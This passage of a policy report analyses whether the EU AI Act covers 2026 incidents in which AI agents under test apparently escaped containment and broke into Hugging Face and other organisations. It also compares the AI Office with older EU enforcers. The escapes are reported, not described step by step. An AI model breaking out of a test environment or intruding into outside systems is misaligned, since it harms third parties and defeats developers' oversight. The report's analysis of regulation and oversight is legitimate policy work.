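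In November, three AI policy and safety groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to the leaders of the EU's member states. They called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, Uuk reports. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their own models. That demand is well founded in this case, since the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that nearly all public knowledge of the breach came from OpenAI itself. The main exceptions are Hugging Face's own findings and a separate review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and that review depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

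### Whether the AI Act covers tests

Three passages of the Act favour the developers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

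Article 55 favours the Commission. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. The Act does not explain how these passages fit together, and no court has ruled on the question.

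#### The argument that tests are excluded

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The think tank cep takes a similar view of the Hugging Face breach in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The duties to secure models and report incidents apply to providers of models on the market, but this model was unreleased and the test was internal.

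This reading is more natural for OpenAI's internal research model, because the company did not supply it to anybody. The exclusion is also sensible, because researchers need to be able to try out unfinished models without preparing the documents that a commercial release requires, and regulators should be especially reluctant to discourage safety tests.

Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains within the Act. The Commission can make little use of this exception because the phrase refers to planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, such as trying out a diagnostic tool in a hospital. The agents ended up among real systems, but neither company had planned a trial there.

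#### The Commission's argument from effects in the EU

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

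The comparison is appealing as policy, because an attack does the same harm to a company in Lyon whether or not the model was on sale, but it has less support in the text. Article 2(8) makes the exclusion depend on whether a model has reached the market and does not mention the effects of a test. The Commission could answer that only "testing" is excluded, and that breaking into a stranger's servers is no longer a test. Even if a court agreed, the Commission would still have to identify a duty that OpenAI had broken as a provider, and OpenAI may not be the provider of a model it never intended to sell.

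#### The argument from models already on sale

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released and is available in Europe, and that its provider has duties under the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market, so as worded it does not exempt tests of a model already on the market.

This argument is the easiest to reconcile with the text. It may also apply to two of Anthropic's incidents, since Claude Opus 4.7 and the model behind Mythos 5 have both been on sale. However, a test run before a model's release would still be excluded, and Anthropic has not given a date for each incident, saying only that the earliest was in April.

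There could also be a dispute about whether the company tested the same model that it sells. Anthropic removed separate safeguards, such as systems that block dangerous requests, but left its models' safety training in place, so the tested models were probably legally the same as the ones it sells. OpenAI used versions that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and could argue that these were different models that it had never released.

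The larger drawback for the Commission is that GPT-5.6 Sol did not carry out most of the intrusion. A case limited to that model would cover only a copied attack and some misplaced test data.

#### The argument from the duty to assess risks

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic sell systemic-risk models in Europe, so both have duties under Article 55. On this view, the Commission could examine whether OpenAI had adequately considered what its models might do in a hacking test, without having to treat the escape itself as an infringement. The decision to continue the test after the alert of 27 June would be an obvious subject for its questions.

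The Act's notification rule gives this argument some support because it can require a provider to tell the Commission about a model still in training. The legislators evidently wanted the Commission to know about such models before their release.

A developer could reply that the notification rule and Article 55 both concern models on their way to the market. "Development" would then include the development of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but not of a separate research model that stays inside the company. This argument has some merit because it gives "development" a meaning while preserving the research exclusion. It would be weaker if the research model helped create a product, perhaps by producing training data for it.

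#### What each reading would leave uncovered

| Reading of the Act | What it would cover from the 2026 incidents | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All internal testing is excluded | None of them | Every escape from a test, however serious |
| The Act applies once an escape affects the EU market | The Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's incidents if they affected the EU | Near misses, and escapes that affect only other countries |
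| The Act applies to tests of models already on sale | GPT-5.6 Sol's part, and perhaps two of Anthropic's incidents | Models that a company has not released or never will |
| Providers must assess risks from all their model development | Potentially all of them | Developers with no systemic-risk model on the EU market |

If the AI Act were read as excluding all internal testing, companies' research would still have to comply with other EU legislation, such as data protection law, and with national laws against hacking. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. But courts hear such cases after the damage is done, and under that reading no EU authority could use the AI Act to check beforehand whether a developer's test environments were secure.

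It could also encourage companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, because they would escape supervision for as long as they did so. Yet internal hacking tests often run with fewer safeguards than a public product.

The Commission's reading has a different weakness, because whether the Act applied would depend on where an agent's victims happened to be. Anthropic has not named the three organisations, but the Act might apply if one was in Munich and not if all three were in Chicago, even though the companies' containment would be equally poor in both cases. The importance of location under this reading probably explains why the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

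Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing. Even under the Commission's interpretation, it could not have intervened when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, unless they had already affected the EU market. A clearer rule would probably require amending Article 2.

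#### Requests are safer than fines

The dispute affects a possible fine more than it affects the requests. The Commission may ask a provider for information that it needs to assess compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have duties for the models they sell in Europe. The Commission also needs to know which models were involved, and when, before it can decide whether the exclusion applies. Both companies replied, which avoided an early court case about the limits of the Act.

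The ban on retroactive penalties is a second obstacle to a fine, separate from the research exclusion. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July. Both dates are before the Commission gained the power to fine, so it would be very hard to fine either company for the break-ins themselves.

The Commission would have a better case against a failing that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected or an incident report still missing. The question about how the companies had changed their practices would help it find such a failing. The companies may have prevented such a case by acting quickly. OpenAI said on 26 August that it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and monitoring its models' reasoning more closely. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests continuously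 and check outside evaluators more strictly.

### How quickly the Commission responded

The table counts the days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The breach of Hugging Face had begun ten days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own tests | 2 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents | 9 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 12 |
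| 24 August | The Commission sends its first requests | 34 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their review | 36 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the Commission has questioned both companies in connection with the incidents | 85 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may follow | 136 |

The Commission sent its first requests 44 days after the breach began and 25 days after Anthropic's disclosure. It could not have issued a binding request in the first 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, before its powers began. On 31 July, its officials could only tell the press that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported. The first requests followed three weeks after the powers began, which is quick for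 a public authority working in August with a small staff. But the Office may have prepared many of the questions before the incidents, because most of them concerned duties that had existed for a year.

The Commission took longer to ask about the incidents themselves. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the date, it sent those questions between 72 and 102 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which the EU's cybersecurity agency was already using by 10 September. A regulator that asks about a model's safeguards in October may get answers about a model the company no longer considers its best.

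The American authorities were not clearly faster. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to Axios as cited by Bot Mutiny. This was 51 days after the European Commission's first requests. But the FTC had confirmed an investigation of the two companies and others by 30 September, while the European Commission had still not opened formal proceedings in early December. The comparison is rough, because the FTC's investigation concerns consumer protection, and the European Commission can gather evidence for a long time before it opens proceedings.

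METR and Redwood Research had access to evidence sooner than either authority. They were working with OpenAI on a review of the models' behaviour by 29 July and published it on 26 August, two days after the first EU requests. Unlike a regulator with binding powers, they needed OpenAI's consent. Their review shows that outside experts with the necessary access could examine such an incident within about a month.

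Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic found it on 24 July, and the Commission sent its first requests a month later. A faster Commission could have shortened only that last month, because the AI Office does no monitoring of its own inside the companies and learns of an incident when a developer or a victim reports it.

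## How older EU-level enforcers have fared

Four months of enforcement is too little to judge the AI Office by, but four older EU regimes have much longer records. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with one taking the lead on each company. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, supervises credit rating agencies. Inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) check nuclear material inside the member states.

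### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is the closest match to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. DG CONNECT, a department of the Commission, enforces both laws, and both require companies to assess the systemic risks of their own products.

The Commission's 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act would have left each platform mainly under the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters. In 2021, after seeing a backlog of GDPR cases develop in Ireland, where most of the American platforms are based, the member states chose to give the Commission sole charge of the extra duties for the largest platforms. Ireland is the home country of 16 of the 25 services on the Commission's July 2026 list of those it supervises.

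Duties under the Digital Services Act began for the first group of platforms on 25 August 2023. The Commission sent its first information request, to the social network X, 48 days later, and opened its first proceedings, also against X, on 18 December. It imposed its first fine on 5 December 2025, more than 27 months after the duties began. By late July 2026 it had fined three companies a total of €870 million.

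| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Months from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 24 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 19 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 28 |

The Commission began its case against X with breaches that were fairly easy to prove. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three: a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users about who was behind an account, an unreliable archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. Outsiders could observe all three. The harder part of the investigation, on illegal content and the manipulation of information, was still open in January 2026.

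The Temu case is more relevant to AI models. In its preliminary findings, the Commission criticised the online marketplace for a risk assessment that relied on general industry information instead of evidence about its own site. The AI Office will have to judge developers' Model Reports in the same way. Temu has since promised a risk analysis tailored to its platform and "reliable metrics" for its countermeasures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The Commission accepted that plan on 26 October 2026, two years after it opened the case.

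Cases against Meta have taken longer still. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had opened those proceedings in April 2024, so it took 31 months to reach a provisional view, to which Meta can now reply.

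The Commission has acted quickly once, in the case of TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos and that TikTok had launched without first assessing the risks. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and announced at the same time that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and 105 days after the proceedings opened, the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw them from the EU legally binding. A credible threat to stop a product evidently worked faster than the prospect of a fine, but TikTok was giving up only a minor feature, and an AI developer would probably fight harder to keep its best model.

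#### Staff, money and court cases

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the staff time spent on the main supervisory tasks under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2025 at about 138 full-time equivalents, or nearly six for each of the 24 services then designated. This figure excludes some other DSA work. The Commission recruited 80 people during the year, later than planned. In 2025 it sent more than 80 information requests, opened four proceedings, issued seven sets of preliminary findings and imposed one fine.

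Platforms pay for most DSA enforcement through an annual supervisory fee. Enforcement cost €46.14 million in 2025, of which €42.56 million was for tasks covered by the fee. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model providers, so the AI Office has to compete for money from the EU budget.

Meta, TikTok and Google have also challenged the fee in five court cases, Euronews reported in March 2025. In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's fees, because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the mistake. A model provider could similarly argue that the Commission used the wrong kind of act when it added interim measures to its AI Act powers by implementing regulation.

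The Commission has done better in cases about which platforms the law covers. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that Zalando, Amazon and the pornography site Stripchat all lost their challenges in the General Court, though Zalando and Amazon have appealed. Amazon won a temporary order postponing its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned that order.

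#### The investigation of Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that about 23,000 of these images were of children.

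The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X first sent it a special risk report, as the DSA requires for a change with a critical impact on a platform's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against xAI, so the DSA let it act about six months earlier than the AI Act would have. But the DSA covers Grok only as part of X, and would not have covered a developer without a very large platform.

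Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission had these reports but apparently did not act on the omission until the harm had occurred. The Code of Practice has a similar weakness, because developers compile most of the list of risks themselves.

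On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case opened, Vergnolle described it as undecided. She considers it a test of the whole law because nobody seriously disputes that this material is illegal. That makes it easier than most AI cases in one respect, but the Commission still has to prove that X's assessment and safeguards were inadequate, not just that illegal images appeared.

#### ChatGPT as a search engine

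The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

ChatGPT's DSA designation concerns its search function, which had 159.1 million users, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They see the decision as confirming that the DSA can cover kinds of service that did not exist when legislators wrote it. OpenAI had reported about 120 million search users in autumn 2025, so ChatGPT remained outside the strictest rules for most of a year after it had clearly qualified.

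The Commission now oversees OpenAI under two laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA gives the Commission some tools that the AI Act lacks, such as compulsory independent audits and researchers' access to data. It also allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models, and daily penalties for companies that do not comply. However, these tools apply to the search service and would not let the Commission examine whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon.

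### National enforcement under the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, shows what the AI Act's negotiators avoided by giving model supervision to the Commission. It set common rules on personal data but left enforcement to national authorities. A company active in several countries deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main European establishment. This "one-stop shop" spares it 27 parallel investigations. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings all the authorities together, issues a binding decision.

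The first large fine came from outside this system. In January 2019, only eight months after the GDPR began to apply, the French authority fined Google €50 million. It had concluded that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions and that Ireland therefore had no right to lead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took almost 31 months to fine a large technology company. In December 2020 it fined Twitter €450,000, mainly for reporting a data breach late.

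Other national data protection authorities have repeatedly pushed Ireland's authority towards heavier penalties. The Irish authority planned to fine WhatsApp €30 to €50 million in 2021 but imposed €225 million after the European Data Protection Board intervened. In 2023 it did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the Board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. The Board corrected what most of the other authorities saw as leniency, but each dispute added months to the case.

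Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, use the GDPR as evidence that EU enforcement is uneven. German authorities issued 416 fines in 2024, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. They add that the Irish authority closes 99.93 percent of complaints without ruling on their substance and has yet to finish an inquiry into Google.

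The claims about Ireland come from noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, two groups that campaign for stricter enforcement and bring complaints themselves. The 99.93 percent figure also makes Ireland look more passive than it is, because an authority can resolve a complaint without a formal decision, such as by getting a company to delete someone's data. The number of fines is also a poor measure of their effect. By mid-2025 Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines, the highest total in the EU. The stronger criticism is that one small country's authority has had to handle the most important cases for the whole EU, and people in the 26 other countries have had to wait for it.

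The EU has kept this structure but tried to speed up enforcement. A regulation adopted in November 2025 will normally give a lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in a cross-border case, and up to 12 more if the case is complex. The deadlines take effect in April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

Had the AI Act copied the GDPR's one-stop shop, Ireland would probably have supervised most of the leading models, since Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have European subsidiaries there. Ireland would have had to compete with the UK's AI Security Institute for model evaluators, and France would have supervised Mistral, its own national champion.

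### ESMA and the credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a government or company is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that then collapsed. The EU first made national authorities supervise the agencies jointly, but this was cumbersome, and investors in every member state relied on the same ratings. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took over supervision on 1 July 2011. Three American-owned groups, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the market.

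A credit rating agency established in the EU must register with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) before it can issue ratings for regulatory use. ESMA can demand documents and telephone records, question staff, inspect offices without warning, impose fines and withdraw the registration. It may not interfere with the content of a rating or the method behind it, which protects the agencies from political pressure. In 2011, when downgrades were worsening the euro crisis, the commissioner Michel Barnier considered letting ESMA suspend the ratings of countries that were negotiating rescue loans, but dropped the idea.

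ESMA issued its first public sanction almost three years after it took over supervision of credit rating agencies. In June 2014 it reprimanded Standard & Poor's, without a fine, over a November 2011 email that had wrongly suggested a downgrade of France. It imposed its first fine, €30,000 on the Canadian agency DBRS, four years after taking over. Larger fines followed, including €5.1 million for Fitch in 2019 over conflicts of interest and €3.7 million for Moody's in 2021 on similar grounds.

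The regulation on credit rating agencies lists each possible infringement and sets a basic fine of at most €750,000 for it, which ESMA then adjusts. The Meroni doctrine helps to explain why the rules are so detailed, since legislators had to limit ESMA's discretion. The fines are tiny for companies that earn billions, so ESMA's influence on the rating agencies depends more on inspections, publicity and control of registration.

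ESMA also separates roles that the Commission combines. An independent investigating officer prepares a case, and a board of the heads of the national supervisors decides it. The company can appeal to a separate Board of Appeal before going to court. In 2018 ESMA fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for issuing ratings without registration. The Board of Appeal agreed that they had broken the rules but cancelled the fines because the banks had not been negligent.

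ESMA employs a few hundred people, and only a few dozen of them have worked on rating agencies. This has been enough to monitor three large groups and a number of small ones continuously, which suggests that a small team can supervise a concentrated industry. But the rating business changes slowly, and ESMA's supervisors check an agency's procedures rather than whether its ratings are right, while the AI Office has to judge the AI models themselves.

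### Euratom's nuclear inspectors

Euratom is the oldest of the four and has the most intrusive powers over physical sites. Its treaty took effect in 1958, when six countries wanted to develop nuclear power together and to keep one another, West Germany in particular, from secretly diverting material to weapons. They tasked the Commission with verifying that nuclear material is used only as declared.

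Operators must keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium and report them to the Commission. Its inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. Under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, they have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to all people who deal with the material. National officials may accompany them but may not delay them. If a state or an operator resists, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the President's approval afterwards.

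Under the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can warn a company, withdraw financial or technical help, place it under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. These four sanctions do not include fines. The Commission appears to have imposed its first formal sanction in 1990, 32 years after the treaty took effect. A fuel factory at Lingen in Germany had sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake, and the Commission placed the company under administration. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993.

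Euratom was active during the long wait before this sanction. Inspectors who visit regularly can get an error in the accounts corrected on the spot, so most problems never become formal cases. But their access has practical limits. In 2004 the Commission ordered the UK to deal with an old storage pond at Sellafield where radiation and poor visibility kept inspectors from verifying the material.

#### Military material

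France was planning its own nuclear weapons when it negotiated the Euratom Treaty. Article 84 therefore excludes defence material from inspection while it is being specially processed for that purpose, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment. Civilian material in France is still inspected, so the boundary depends on how the state intends to use the material and how far processing has gone.

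The Commission argued that the UK should have supplied data on its plans for dismantling a small reactor that the Royal Navy had used for training. In 2005 the Court of Justice ruled that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy at all, even though the relevant article contained no explicit exception. The AI Act explicitly excludes military systems, so the Commission would have even less room to argue that the Act covers them.

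AI models are harder than plutonium to divide between civilian and military use, because the same model can have both uses at once. A kilogram of plutonium is in either a civilian store or a military one, and inspectors can weigh it.

### How the AI Office compares

| Enforcer | Staff for this work | Access to companies | First sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, DSA | About 138 full-time equivalents on the main tasks in 2025 | Documents, data, algorithms and premises | 27 months after the duties began |
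| Irish authority, GDPR | More than 200 | Documents, data and premises | 31 months, for a large technology company |
| ESMA, rating agencies | A few dozen | Documents, telephone records and premises | 35 months for a reprimand, 48 for a fine |
| Euratom | On the order of 100 inspectors | All relevant places, data and people | About 32 years |
| AI Office | 71 in the two enforcement units | Documents and the model itself, including its weights | None after four months |

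The Commission took 27 months to issue its first fine under the DSA, not much less than the 31 months the Irish authority took under the GDPR, although the Commission's first case was larger and more complicated. Central enforcement helps more by making one body responsible for the result and avoiding months of argument between national authorities afterwards.

So far the AI Office has kept roughly the pace of the DSA team. It sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, compared with 48 days under the DSA. The DSA team opened its first proceedings after 115 days, whereas the Commission had opened none under the AI Act after 126 days. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 and took as long as it did in the three DSA cases that ended in fines, it would impose a fine between July 2028 and April 2029. The companies would have replaced the models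 several times by then.

The AI Office has two advantages over the DSA team. Its testers can examine the product from the inside, and the Commission can itself order a model off the market. Peers notes that a ban on a platform under the DSA has a very high threshold and requires a court. But the AI Office lacks the DSA's supervisory fee and clear daily penalties, and the AI Act's chapter on models gives it no general right to enter a developer's offices. It also has nothing like ESMA's mandatory registration before a company starts work, or Euratom's regular presence on site.

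#### Exposure to political pressure

The AI Office, like the DSA team, depends on the Commission's political leaders. The US government has announced that it will join X's court challenge to the €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In December 2025, the United States also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, from entering the country. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), an essay published nine days before the fine, already treated geopolitics as one factor in the Commission's enforcement decisions.

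The Commission fined X despite this pressure. Its two larger fines went to marketplaces with Chinese owners, but three cases are too few to show that it finds American companies harder to punish. The amounts also depend on the companies' size and the gravity of each breach.

The clearest example of interference comes from outside the DSA. Zenner and Koomen, citing the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, write that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed that a fine over Google Search be delayed after her competition officials had already prepared it. They also say the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while the US was threatening tariffs. Fines under the AI Act need approval from the same leadership, which also negotiates with Washington on trade and security.

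Other enforcers face different political pressures. Ireland's authority is legally independent, but the country depends heavily on tax and jobs from the companies it supervises. That gives critics reason to suspect government interference, though slow cases do not prove it. ESMA has more distance from the Commission, but national supervisors decide its cases. Euratom's inspectors work inside the Commission, as the AI Office does, and member states excluded military material from inspection in advance to protect their most sensitive interest.

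Zenner and Koomen propose moving enforcement out of the Commission in two steps. In 2027, the existing EU bodies would form a forum to share evidence and methods. During the 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would turn an agency that now manages funding for health and digital projects into one that can investigate and fine very large platforms and providers of general-purpose models. This agency would be further from trade negotiations, but its powers would have to comply with the Meroni doctrine. ESMA's small fines show how tightly legislators may limit an agency's powers for that reason.

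## What the cases show about oversight above the national level

The table compares the seven cases. The last column is a judgement, because most of the problems had more than one cause.

| Case | Power or task handed over | What worked | What held it back | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Sole power over general-purpose models, to the Commission | All 27 governments accepted a single enforcer | The power to fine came a year after the duties | The law |
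| The Code of Practice | The detailed rules, to 13 independent experts | The text was ready before the duties began | It sets no common limit on acceptable risk | Developers, whose signatures it needed |
| The signing of the code | The choice of how to comply, to developers | Every leading American developer except Meta signed at least part | Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek stayed out | Developers |
| Staffing | Technical judgement, to the AI Office | The Office grew from about 85 people to 145 in 19 months | Only 71 work in the two enforcement units | Staffing |
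| Claude Mythos | Power to inspect models, not yet in force | ENISA got a version after five months | Access needed Anthropic's consent and, for a time, Washington's | The law and another government |
| The first requests | Power to demand information | OpenAI and Anthropic replied | The Act may not cover internal tests | The law |
| Older EU-level enforcers | Power over platforms, personal data, rating agencies and nuclear material | All four regimes eventually produced sanctions | The first sanction usually took more than two years | The law, mainly its procedures |

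Only the first requests and the older regimes involve an authority whose binding powers were in force. The other five cases mostly took place before 2 August 2026. They are good evidence that the EU can agree on rules and persuade developers to sign a code, but weak evidence about what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate.

The obstacles also differ in who can remove them. The EU can pay for more staff and amend the AI Act, as it did in less than eight months with the Digital Omnibus, but it cannot change an American export order. Another government was a main cause in only one of the seven cases, but that case matters most for a global body, which would constantly have to deal with such governments.

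In several cases the Commission found it easier to obtain information than to judge it. OpenAI and Anthropic answered its questions within about three months, while its officials took 31 months to reach a provisional view on scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. A global body would probably have the same difficulty. It would benefit more from additional people who can understand a developer's evidence than from a wider power to demand documents.

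### Why states delegate

Political scientists usually treat delegation as a bargain in which a state gives up some control to get something it could not easily produce alone. In the classic accounts, the main benefits are credible promises and expertise, and the main drawback is lost sovereignty.

#### Credible promises

Giandomenico Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) explains how delegation can make a government's promises believable. A government that adopts strict rules today may want to relax them later, perhaps because an election is near or a national company is in trouble. Other governments and investors know this, so they do not fully trust it to keep the rules. It can gain their trust by handing the decision to a body that does not share the temptation, such as an independent central bank. Majone concluded that this body has to be free from political instructions, because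 a delegate that obeys politicians will give in to the same temptations.

The AI Office meets this condition only in part. If France supervised Mistral, other governments would have reason to suspect favouritism. The French government cannot tell the Commission how to treat Mistral, so the member states' promise to one another is fairly credible. But the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, which makes its promise to fine an American developer less credible than its promise to treat a French one like any other. A global body that did not negotiate trade could do better on this point.

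#### Expertise and control

Mark Pollack examined the EU's institutions as agents of the member states in *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda Setting in the European Community* (1997). In his account, states delegate to an agent so that it will monitor whether they all keep an agreement, fill gaps in that agreement, write technical rules and propose new ones. The agent soon knows more than the states do and may pursue its own aims, so states attach controls such as committees of national officials, review by a court and a say over the budget.

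The AI Act fits most of this description. Article 55 leaves many details open, and the Commission fills them in through guidelines, the code of practice and its decisions on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. Member states still vote on implementing acts through a committee, can give advice through the AI Board before an evaluation, and help set the budget.

The part about expertise fits less well, because the Commission had none to offer. The AI Office did not exist when the negotiators chose the Commission in December 2023. The member states delegated to build up expertise in one place, and the results have been slow. Scholars warned that the new bodies had too few resources to examine the evidence they would have to review. Burnat and Davidson (2026) list Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, among those scholars in *Scaling, Lock-In,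 and Proxy Compliance*, which covers why companies can comply on paper without reducing harm.

Pollack also argued that an agent has more freedom when the states would struggle to agree to take its powers back. The Commission is in this position because only it can propose an amendment to the AI Act, and the Council normally has to be unanimous to change the proposal against the Commission's wishes. A state that dislikes the result can only leave the EU, as the UK did. Most treaties let a member withdraw by giving notice, so a global AI body would have to be much more careful not to offend its largest members.

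#### The cost to sovereignty

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two American scholars of international institutions, argued in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998) that a permanent organisation adds centralisation and independence to ordinary diplomacy. Centralisation lets states pool money and staff, and independence makes the organisation's findings acceptable to states that distrust each other. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), they argued that binding rules with an outside enforcer limit what a government can do. This loss of control is small for technical standards and greatest for national security. When the loss would be large, or when nobody can foresee how the rules will work out, states tend to prefer vague or voluntary commitments.

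If this theory is right, governments with few leading developers will accept binding rules on AI sooner than governments with many, and all governments will keep military uses out of those rules. The EU has adopted binding rules that exclude military uses, while the network of AI institutes that includes the United States has remained voluntary.

The theory that states accept supranational oversight when they have little to lose can be made to fit any agreement after the fact, by assuming this was true of the states that agreed. A fairer test is whether the states with the most to lose resisted the most. France and Germany, which had Mistral and Aleph Alpha to protect, led the opposition to binding rules in 2023. But Italy joined them without a comparably prominent developer, and all three objected more to the rules themselves than to enforcement by the Commission. This gives the theory moderate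 support.

### What could carry over to a global body

Twenty-seven governments let one authority supervise a technology that many of them call strategic, largely to avoid repeating the same tests. That reason is stronger with 193 countries. Most governments will never be able to hire a team that can evaluate a frontier model, so without a shared evaluator they would have to trust the developer or a foreign government.

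Developers have also shown that they will answer to an authority outside their own country, as all of them would have to under a global body. American signatories send the AI Office unredacted safety frameworks, although Google had warned that the rules could expose trade secrets. A developer that shares these documents with the AI Office would find it hard to argue that no international body could be trusted with them.

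The division of labour between legislators and experts may be the easiest part of the EU system to copy. Legislators set the duties in the AI Act, and experts wrote the methods later, when they knew more about the models. A treaty needs this arrangement more than an EU law does, because amending a treaty can take many years. The EU can also call on a standing Scientific Panel, whose 60 members come from fields including frontier research, engineering, technical auditing and industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI Act enforcement with new expert bodies*. A global panel could draw on more countries, including the two with most of the leading laboratories.

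The experts who drafted the code let each company answer the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. They could do this only because the Commission can challenge the company's answer. A treaty that copied the code but gave no one the Commission's powers would leave developers to judge their own risks.

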